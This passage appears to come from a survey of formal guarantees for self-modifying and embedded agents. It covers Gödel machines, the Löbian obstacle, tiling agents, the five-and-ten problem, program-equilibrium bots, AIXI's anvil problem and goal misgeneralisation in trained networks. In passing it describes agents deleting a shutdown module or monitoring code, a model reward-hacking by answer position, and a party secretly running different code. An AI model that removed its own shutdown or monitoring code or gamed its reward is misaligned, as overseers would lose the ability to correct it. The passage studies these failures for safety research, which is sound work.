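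## Keeping a proof valid when the agent rewrites itself

An agent that can edit its own code could delete a shutdown module or replace the decision procedure that engineers verified. The original proof doesn't cover the replacement. If the agent rewrites itself repeatedly, the proved property has to hold after every rewrite. In 2008, Yudkowsky hoped for a guarantee that would last through as many as a billion rewrites.

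### Surviving a billion rewrites

Suppose each rewrite independently has a probability p of destroying the property. The chance that the property survives n rewrites is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. For a billion rewrites:

| Chance that one rewrite fails | Chance that a billion all succeed |
|---|---|
| One in a million | Less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |
| One in a billion | 0.37 |
| One in a trillion | 0.999 |

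A failure rate of one in a million would be excellent in most engineering, but here it makes failure practically certain. Testing can't establish a rate of one in a trillion, because even if a test could detect every harmful rewrite, engineers would need about three trillion tests without a failure to be 95% confident of it.

Yudkowsky compares the problem with chip design. A chip may have 155 million transistors, and the manufacturer can't patch it after selling it, so engineers prove the design correct and have a machine verify the proof. In the 2005 message that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky says no known algorithm could find such a proof on its own within the age of the universe, but people can make the search feasible by choosing the lemmas (intermediate results). He hoped that an AI as good at deduction as a human mathematician could do the same for its own rewrites. AI systems can now write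 proofs millions of lines long, so finding the proofs is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2005.

The axioms are a bigger problem, because proofs about rewrites need axioms about the computer and its surroundings that are true, not merely consistent. Suppose every proof relies on the axiom that the reservoir gate opens within two minutes of a command, and there is a 1% chance that this is false. If nothing else can go wrong, the property has at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of rewrites. That is much better than 37%, but more proofs that rely on the same axiom can't improve it, and if the axiom is false, the guarantee may fail for all billion rewrites at once. Hardware faults during the checks are a separate risk that can still build up with each rewrite.

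### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It begins with a problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The proof searcher uses standard axioms of arithmetic and probability together with axioms about the machine's own situation. If a Gödel machine controlled the reservoir gate, any of the latter could be wrong:

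| Axioms about | What they describe | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | The real processor sometimes miscalculates |
| Initial state | The machine's own starting code | The installed code differs from the description |
| Environment | The probability distributions that the surroundings might follow | They leave out storms that come without a forecast |
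| Rewards | Which inputs count as reward, and what each action costs | A flood costs 10 instead of 100 |
| Utility | The total to maximise, such as expected reward over the machine's lifetime | It leaves out the farmer's field |

A machine can contain a full description of its own code without circularity, just as a program can print its own source code.

The search for a rewrite works like this:

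1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives more time to those it initially considers more promising. In phase i, a program with initial probability P gets up to 2ⁱP steps. If P is 1/1,024, it gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20.
2. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording what is currently in the machine's memory, so they can't insert an invalid step. They also write a candidate rewrite.
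3. A checking instruction tests whether the last line of the proof has the following form, where u is utility and t is a time:

> u(start the rewrite at time t) > u(keep running the current program at time t)

4. If it does, and there is still enough time before t, the machine waits until t and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite may change all of the software, including the proof searcher.

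By Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", meaning that starting it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This follows because the right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the current program would go on to do, including finding better rewrites. Suppose the rewrite available now is worth 10, and further searching would find one worth 15 but lose 2 through the delay. Waiting is worth 13, so the inequality is false and the machine should keep searching. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that doing so is better according to the old one.

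The theorem establishes facts about real outcomes only if the axioms are true, and consistency doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the environment axioms state that every storm comes with a forecast of at least 1/11. The machine might then prove that it can save time by deleting the code that watches the river. If it then deleted that code, the town would flood in the first storm without such a forecast, even if the axioms were consistent.

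Even with true axioms, the theorem only compares the rewrite with carrying on as before. It doesn't show that the machine will ever find a rewrite, since the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. It also doesn't show that people will like the result. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, where the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

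The Gödel machine therefore has a proof about its decision procedure, and its axioms include the premises that connect decisions to outcomes, so people can at least inspect them. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors, and suggests a version in which every theorem is true only with some probability. That would be more realistic, but it would bring back the small risks that proof was supposed to remove.

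### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine* they test each change instead. They started with one coding agent, built on a fixed language model, that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, their system picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studied its own test logs, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

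The agents' scores rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix problems in existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents improved their tools and working methods but could not change the language model or the rules for selecting agents. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses a measure based on all of an agent's descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

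These are real improvements, which the original Gödel machine has never produced. But the archive also keeps agents with lower scores because they may lead to better ones later, and a rewrite only has to preserve the ability to edit code. Even if the first agent never deleted a user's files, a descendant could start deleting them and still score well.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard between proof and ordinary testing. Each change needs statistical evidence of improvement, and a single limit applies to the total risk of error across all changes. For example, engineers who accepted a 5% risk overall could allow 2.5% for the first change, 1.25% for the next, and so on, so that the total would never exceed 5% however many changes followed. Improvement is measured on a specified evaluation, so the evidence is only as good as that evaluation.

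Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check can accept all real improvements and nothing else. They assume that the check always finishes and that an agent may be any program. In their simplest case, a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad otherwise, and the current program outputs 0. The proposed replacement runs the check on itself. If the check accepts the replacement, the replacement outputs 0, so the check has accepted a program that is no better. If the check rejects the replacement, the replacement outputs 1, so the check has rejected an improvement. The result also holds for randomised checks with a bounded chance of error.

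The Gödel machine rejects some good rewrites to avoid accepting bad ones, which is the safer trade-off. Limited testing can detect every improvement in the test score, but Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises each time while the true score falls. For example, a controller could respond faster after each update but also use up memory faster, so that it passes every one-hour test but crashes earlier in the week with each update.

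### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that accepts only proved rewrites faces a different difficulty. Suppose it acts only when a theory T, such as arithmetic with some axioms about the world, proves that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The successor may have better information or more time to think, so the agent can't list the successor's future actions and check each one.

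The obvious argument for building the successor is that it will perform an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so everything the successor does will be safe. The agent needs to carry out this argument in T, so T has to prove "if T proves that action b is safe, then b is safe" for any b the successor might choose.

Löb's theorem shows why this fails. Write Prov(φ) for "T proves φ". As *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states the theorem, if T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ itself. The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct ψ so that T proves it equivalent to Prov(ψ) → φ. Now assume that T proves Prov(φ) → φ, and reason inside T:

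1. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T also proves the equivalent sentence, Prov(ψ) → φ.
2. T can verify its own proofs by calculation, so if it proves ψ, it also proves Prov(ψ).
3. Together, these give a proof of φ in T. By the initial assumption, φ is then true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 have established Prov(ψ) → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
5. T can verify that proof too, so it proves Prov(ψ). With Prov(ψ) → φ, this gives φ.

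So T can prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" only for actions that it already proves safe. The agent would itself have to prove each action safe, which defeats the purpose of a successor that can work things out later. If T proved "if T proves S, then S" for every sentence S, it would prove it for 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove 0 = 1, which a consistent T can't do. Yudkowsky and the researcher Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

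People can avoid this problem by deciding to trust T and running the agent. The agent can't, because it acts only on what T proves. Doing nothing doesn't help the agent either. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent can't even affirm that its reasoning was sound before the modification.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine when the value of a rewrite depends on proofs that the new version will find later. Schmidhuber correctly says that a proof of the target inequality automatically covers all later rewrites that the present one affects, but this makes the inequality harder to prove, because the proof may have to establish that those later proofs can be trusted. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds a similar problem in standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when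 agents can reason about themselves in this way. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

### Successors that get weaker

One way around the obstacle is to give the parent agent a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be the basic theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. Similarly, T₂ adds the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on.

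An agent that starts with T₃ can rewrite itself only three times, because each successor must use the next theory down: T₂, then T₁, then T₀. The agent with T₀ can't approve another like itself. To allow a billion rewrites, the first agent would have to start a billion levels up. Each successor would also be able to prove less than its parent, although self-improvement is supposed to let it prove more.

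Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, look for agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals. They call this "tiling" because the same pattern repeats. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two of their constructions, each an infinite series of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength.

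The mathematician Benja Fallenstein developed one of these techniques, which uses the symbol κ for an unspecified natural number of levels of trust. Each agent trusts its successor's proofs only at level κ − 1, but because κ has no particular value, the successor can use the same theory as its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that such techniques avoid the obstacle but only partially address the underlying puzzles.

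An agent that trusts its successors too easily has the opposite problem, which Fallenstein and Nate Soares, then both at MIRI, described in 2014 as the procrastination paradox. In the paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point. It proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button itself. The successor reasons the same way, and no agent ever presses it. Fallenstein and Soares showed that simple approaches in their model lead either to this paradox or to the Löbian obstacle, and they offered only partial solutions. A countdown such as κ can prevent endless delay, because a natural number can't keep decreasing forever.

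### Proving that proofs will exist

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, uses a simpler idea that others had suggested years earlier. In the paper's example, a program may be offered chocolate or given the code of a possible successor. The program, and every program in every chain of successors, should accept the chocolate when offered it.

Suppose the program accepts a successor only if T proves that the successor and all later ones will take the chocolate. The program then can't prove that it meets this standard itself, so it rejects an exact copy of itself. Payor instead calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves are good in the same sense.

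The program accepts exactly those successors that T proves good. To prove the program itself good, T must therefore prove that it takes the chocolate, which it does by design, and that whenever T proves a successor good, T proves that successor good. The second claim is trivial, so the program accepts its copy.

The new standard guarantees only that a proof will exist for each successor, and the chocolate is safe only if those proofs are correct. Payor's solution leaves that judgement to the people who chose T, which is reasonable if they have good grounds to trust it. Payor calls the result brittle because the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, even though such a successor would be harmless if T is sound.

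### Agents that reason with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem, which is about proof, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility.

Ordinary expected-utility agents sometimes want to replace their own decision procedure. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the agent sees heads, paying just loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays, and a proof about its original procedure would no longer apply.

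Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. In one version, the agent chooses a policy in advance that specifies a response to every possible observation. If the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, any policy that involves self-modification has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

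The proof is short, but it assumes that the agent works out its response to everything in advance, which no powerful agent could do. A more realistic agent chooses one response at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it presses green on the other occasion with probability q, pressing green is worth $10q on average and pressing red is worth $5(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is below 1/3, although it would earn more by rewriting itself to press green both times.

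The theorem for this version has to assume that such problems don't arise. It also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent can judge how good its future choice will be without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it, and admit that it is rather strong.

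The theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might modify itself anyway. Tiling also preserves bad goals as reliably as good ones. If someone entered −10 instead of −100 for a flood, a controller that satisfied the theorem would have no reason to correct the figure.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, doesn't require the agent to know the value of future choices perfectly. It proves that if the agent's estimate of that value is off by at most ε, its preference for modifying itself is at most ε. It also gives conditions under which the agent learns, so that this preference, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. In one version, the agent has to keep trying every relevant combination of actions, which would be dangerous if some of them can't be undone.

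A long-run average of zero also permits occasional mistakes. An agent that wrongly preferred to rewrite itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make that mistake 1,000 times in the first million rounds, and the average would still tend to zero. But a single rewrite could remove the decision procedure that the theorem describes.

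## Agents that reason about a world containing themselves

An agent's own program is part of the world, just as its successors' programs are. This complicates the most basic step of a decision, comparing what would happen under each action.

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes this precise by treating the environment as a universal computer, which can run any program, and the agent as one of the computations it runs. Most decision theory instead places the agent outside the environment, like someone playing a video game. The player presses buttons and sees pictures, but nothing in the game can alter the player, so the player can work out what each button would do. An embedded agent's choice is itself a fact about the world, which the agent may be able to deduce before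 it acts.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent has the exact source code of the world and of itself. The world's program simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent's program works like this:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
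2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

This agent looks certain to take the 10, but if it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5.

The reason is the way logic treats the word "if". A sentence "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. "If the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is therefore true of any agent that takes the 5. Now let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0":

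1. Suppose S has a proof. A long enough search will find it, or another proof that favours the 5.
2. The agent then takes the 5 and gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's logic can establish this too, because it follows from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

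Every statement the agent proves is true, the hardware is perfect, the world model is exact, and the utilities are right. Engineers could also prove that the agent follows its rule, which is to take the 5 exactly when its search finds a proof that favours the 5. The outcome is still $5 worse than it could have been. Of the four bridging premises, the criterion is at fault, but in an unusual part of it, the word "if". The designers meant "what would happen if", and the logical "if" means something weaker.

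*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that such arguments conflate the existence of a proof with the agent's particular search finding it. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) shows that for a similar agent, the argument works only if the agent knows enough about the order in which it looks for proofs. The agent above takes the 5 if it finds any proof favouring that choice, so the order doesn't matter, but the search does have to be long enough. In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and time, so the problem isn't confined to agents that can search forever.

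### Attempts to repair the agent

The agent also treats the two actions unequally, since it needs a proof to take the 5 but takes the 10 by default. A more balanced agent would look for short proofs first and take whichever action the first suitable proof supports. In this tiny world, that agent takes the 10, because the true payoffs are very easy to prove. But Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* points out that if the world ran a long calculation before paying out the 10, the proof of the true payoffs would become longer. The spurious proof doesn't need to include that calculation, so it would stay about the same length, and the agent might find it first.

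In Slepnev's main example, the agent gets a proof from another program instead of searching for one, and it acts on any valid proof that some action is best. By Löb's theorem, the other program can find a valid proof that makes the agent choose 5 instead of 10. Unlike a mathematician using a machine-checked proof, an agent can't safely use a valid proof about its own actions from a source it doesn't trust, because its response to the proof can make the conclusion true.

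Scott Garrabrant had informally conjectured that proof length might separate genuine consequences of an action from spurious ones. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a world where an agent gets 5 for action 2. For action 1, it gets 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves "if I take action 1, I get 10".

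PA is consistent, so action 1 ought to pay 10. But if the agent took action 1, PA would have proved that the payoff was 10, and so would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, and if PA were inconsistent, the payoff would be 0. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

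Vladimir Nesov proposed a different repair, known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. A sound logic can't contain such a proof, because the agent's action would make the conclusion false. The agent therefore can never prove that it won't take the 10, so it can't use that claim to prove that the 10 is worthless.

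Benson-Tilsen studies a class of simple agents with a hypothetical device that tells them whether any given sentence is provable. For each action, these agents try the possible payoffs in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. An agent that tries 5 first for the smaller bill and 0 first for the larger one takes the 5. Trying the highest possible payoff first for every action has the same effect as playing chicken, and an agent that does this takes the 10. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best result in every world of this kind.

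Benson-Tilsen still finds the method unappealing because the agent sabotages its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep the rule or delete it.

Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. They usually evaluate an action by calculating the probability of each result given that action, which means dividing by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, it has to divide by zero.

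An agent that is slightly uncertain about its own action can calculate the value of each option, but the answer may still not be sensible. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the right path is worth 10 and the left path 5, but a damaged agent also does 100 worth of harm. If the agent goes right, it is almost certainly damaged, so it values going right at about −90. It therefore keeps going left, which means that going right remains a sign of damage and the estimate remains correct.

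The agent could instead try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will learn what the 10 is worth. But doing something once at random can have different results from doing it as a policy. In another example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent interviews for a job as a security guard with someone who can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft but would never hire a guard that steals by design. An agent that learned from its random thefts would therefore overestimate the value of stealing.

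The example in *Embedded Agency* shows that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of what people do when they consider an action they won't take. People have no trouble choosing the $10 bill, and the paper does not predict that intelligent machines will actually leave it on the table. Engineers outside the system can avoid the question by putting different agents into the world's program. They can then prove that the agent in the example earns $5 and that an agent which simply takes the $10 earns $10. These outcome proofs detect a fault here that a decision proof misses.

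### Programs that read each other's code

Outcome proofs are possible here because the whole environment is a program. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use the same feature to prove a good outcome. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each instead of 2.

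The players can also be programs that read each other's source code before they choose. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would then defect against an equivalent program written slightly differently. It could simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulated each other would never finish. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

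When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look self-consistent. Slepnev was the first to show that they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates":

1. By the first program's code, if PA proves B, then A is true. By the second program's code, if PA proves A, then B is true.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B, so both are true.
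3. PA can verify step 2 from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B".
4. Each program's search succeeds, and both cooperate.

As in the five-and-ten problem, a proof that something will happen makes it happen, but here the result is good for both players.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this by adding a second condition. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For that proof it uses a slightly stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. With the payoffs above, each program in the left-hand column scores:

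| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

These theorems are about the scores themselves, not what the programs believe about them. They rest on three premises:

- **Exact source code:** each program reads the code that its opponent is really running.
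- **Enough proof search:** a real program can check only proofs up to some length, and the limit has to be high enough. Critch shows that programs with limited resources can still cooperate in this way.
- **Shared logic:** the two programs can use different theories, but both theories must include a common core strong enough for the argument.

The theories can even contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot whose axioms include "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one whose axioms include "PA is consistent". But the false axiom makes the first program easy to exploit. Suppose its opponent cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. The first program proves that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates, and the opponent defects.

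The first premise is the hardest to satisfy outside mathematics. It is the usual assumption that a machine executes the proved procedure, but here the machine belongs to someone else. A rival company could publish FairBot's code and secretly run DefectBot, and an honest FairBot would then cooperate and score 0.

### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment but is not part of any of them. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and produces its observations and rewards as output. These programs describe how the world responds to actions but not where the actions come from. AIXI assumes it will always choose its actions in the same way.

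*Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's objection that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". Suppose AIXI controlled the reservoir gate from the hut below the dam. It could predict that opening the gate would flood the hut, and even what a camera pointed at its own processor would show. But it could not represent the possibility that the flood would stop the calculation that determines its actions, because in all its hypotheses it is still choosing the gate's position the next day.

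AIXI can consider the hypothesis that its rewards will stop once the hut floods, since a program can easily output zeros forever. However, it can't infer this from the fact that its processor is in the hut. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter suggests that a trainer could watch AIXI and lower its reward as it starts to lift the anvil. This could work for dangers that the trainer recognises in time, but any other danger may destroy AIXI the first time it encounters it.

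The theorems about AIXI's performance don't rule out such behaviour. *Embedded Agency* describes two of these theorems. One states that AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn from its own prior, which is almost true by definition. The other states that a version that acts partly at random eventually does as well as possible in any environment a computer program could simulate. Both assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that the agent's rule produces every action. A world that contains AIXI's own computer violates the first assumption, because AIXI is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable. Dropping an anvil on that computer violates the second, because AIXI's rule then stops producing actions.

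### Putting the agent inside its own model

An obvious remedy is to make the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study this remedy in an agent they call joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts (observations and rewards) as a single sequence produced by an unknown program.

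Joint AIXI's predictions can provably fail in an extremely simple world, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the whole series of rewards falls towards zero. Under ordinary AIXI's model, this probability always stays above some fixed positive number.

Rescaling the model's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1 removes this failure. They can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs the model considers stop producing output. If the model gives 0.6 to one symbol and 0.1 to the other, dividing both by 0.7 gives about 0.86 and 0.14. With this correction, the model eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the agent does. It is an open problem whether the result extends to environments with chance events.

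Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave. The harmful sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one. They had to consider the worst case because AIXI's actions are too complex for any of its own hypotheses to generate.

A reflective oracle removes that mismatch. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the same oracle. If a program queries the oracle about its own next action and then does the opposite, no definite answer can be right, so the oracle answers at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses such an oracle to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. A real program can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but it can't compute how close the approximation is.

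*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, mostly by researchers at Google, applies this approach to groups of agents. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent, so its own choices are evidence about similar agents. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma above thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability p. The expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p for defecting. Cooperating is better when p exceeds 3/4, so an agent that knows it is playing an identical copy cooperates, without proving anything about source code.

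Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. The paper's main convergence theorem is closer than the FairBot theorem to a proof about the agents' decision procedure. It shows that the agents eventually play nearly the best responses to their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how similar they are to each other, if their hypotheses include the true universe.

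Self-prediction also helps an agent avoid damage to itself. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory. Ordinary AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth proposes "self-reflective AIXI", which uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions and plans only the next one. This agent can learn that it behaves badly in those rooms and stay out.

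However, the agent may distrust itself for no good reason. Suppose it is on an island and wants to reach a better one. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, it will jump in only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to choose to swim. If it starts out less confident than that, it never jumps and never learns that it would have swum. An agent that planned its whole route in advance would avoid this problem but would keep returning to the radioactive rooms.

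Wyeth tried to prove in a post that an agent confident enough in its own future choices will act almost optimally. A later note on the post says that the proof is broken, because the agent may underestimate actions it doesn't take, and that the theorem is probably false as stated.

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who devised the delusion box, proposed models in which the agent is more deeply embedded in its environment. In the most extreme one, the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory, and a designer outside the world chooses the bits that lead to the best results. The model covers every kind of damage to the agent, since the environment can overwrite any bit. But Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. The model also leaves the whole problem to the designer, who must predict what the environment will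 do to the bits.

These idealised agents may have little in common with the AI systems that companies now build. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), Wyeth argues that objections about embedding may be less relevant when AI advances fairly gradually. AI systems currently improve themselves more by speeding up software engineering than by rewriting their own code, and pretrained networks are fairly close to the black-box predictor in AIXI. Wyeth, who specialises in AIXI, admits to possible bias and is unsure whether a very capable system would keep pursuing reward once it realised it was part of the world.

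This is a reasonable reply to the five-and-ten problem, which arises for agents that act on proofs about themselves. It is less convincing for the anvil problem, because AI agents already run commands on computers they depend on. A language model trained on human writing can at least represent that it runs on a computer, which none of AIXI's hypotheses can do, but it could still damage that computer.

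## What can be proved about trained neural networks

A decision proof for the reservoir gate is about a rule that a programmer wrote. A neural network instead learns its rule in training, and its weights, sometimes billions of them, are not labelled as beliefs, options or goals. Engineers know the objective they used in training, but this does not prove that the network has that objective as its utility function and maximises it.

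### From the training objective to the trained network

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, name this step the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Let L(f) be the average error that a function f would make across all the situations it will meet after deployment. The assumption is that the trained network f̂ does at least as well as any other function:

> L(f̂) ≤ L(f) for every function f.

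They give three reasons why this fails in practice:

- A network of limited size can't represent every function, so the best one may be out of reach (approximation error).
- Engineers train on a finite sample of situations, and the function that does best on the sample may not do best elsewhere (estimation error).
- Training stops before it finds the best weights even for the sample (optimisation error).

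Stopping training early sometimes produces a network that does better on new data, so Maier and colleagues are not quite right to treat each error as nonnegative. Their conclusion still holds, because the three errors would cancel exactly only by coincidence.

The assumption is very strict. A network that misclassifies one image in a billion violates it, so a violation doesn't show that the network has some other goal. A network could also satisfy the assumption without having any goal. A huge table of correct answers would minimise the error too, but its purpose would exist only in its designer's mind.

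### Learning a different goal

Estimation error is the most worrying of the three for an agent. A vision model may learn to associate leaves with insects because its training photographs show insects on leaves, and then fail to recognise an insect on a bare wall. The same kind of mistake in an agent may lead to goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this as a case where an agent is capable in training and remains capable in new situations, but pursues a different goal in them. The definition excludes an agent that merely bumps into walls in a new maze, because that agent is no longer capable.

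In the classic example, from the early 2020s, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end.

Newer experiments have found the same pattern. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a simulated mouse collects keys and opens chests. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so a fourth key was useless, and the researchers counted keys to test whether the mouse collected them for their own sake. The results suggest that agents that did badly on the intended task could still pursue keys competently. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model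 learned to choose answers by position, and its behaviour also changed on kinds of data it was not trained on.

In the coin game, "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" earn exactly the same score during training, so even a proof that training had found the highest possible score would not show which goal the agent had learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* includes a general lemma that if the training situations fit two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The lemma doesn't give a probability for this. Engineers can remove an ambiguity they have noticed, for instance by moving the coin around during training, but they may not notice every ambiguity.

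### Why every behaviour maximises something

Proving that a trained network maximises some utility function, not necessarily its training objective, is easy but useless, because the same is true of every system. For any system, let π(h) be what it does after a history h of observations and actions. Define a utility function that gives 1 for doing π(h) after h and 0 for doing anything else. The system scores 1 every time, and no other behaviour scores more. By this standard, even a stone is a perfect maximiser. The dogmatic prior, which can make any computable policy optimal for AIXI, is a similar construction that uses beliefs instead of utilities.

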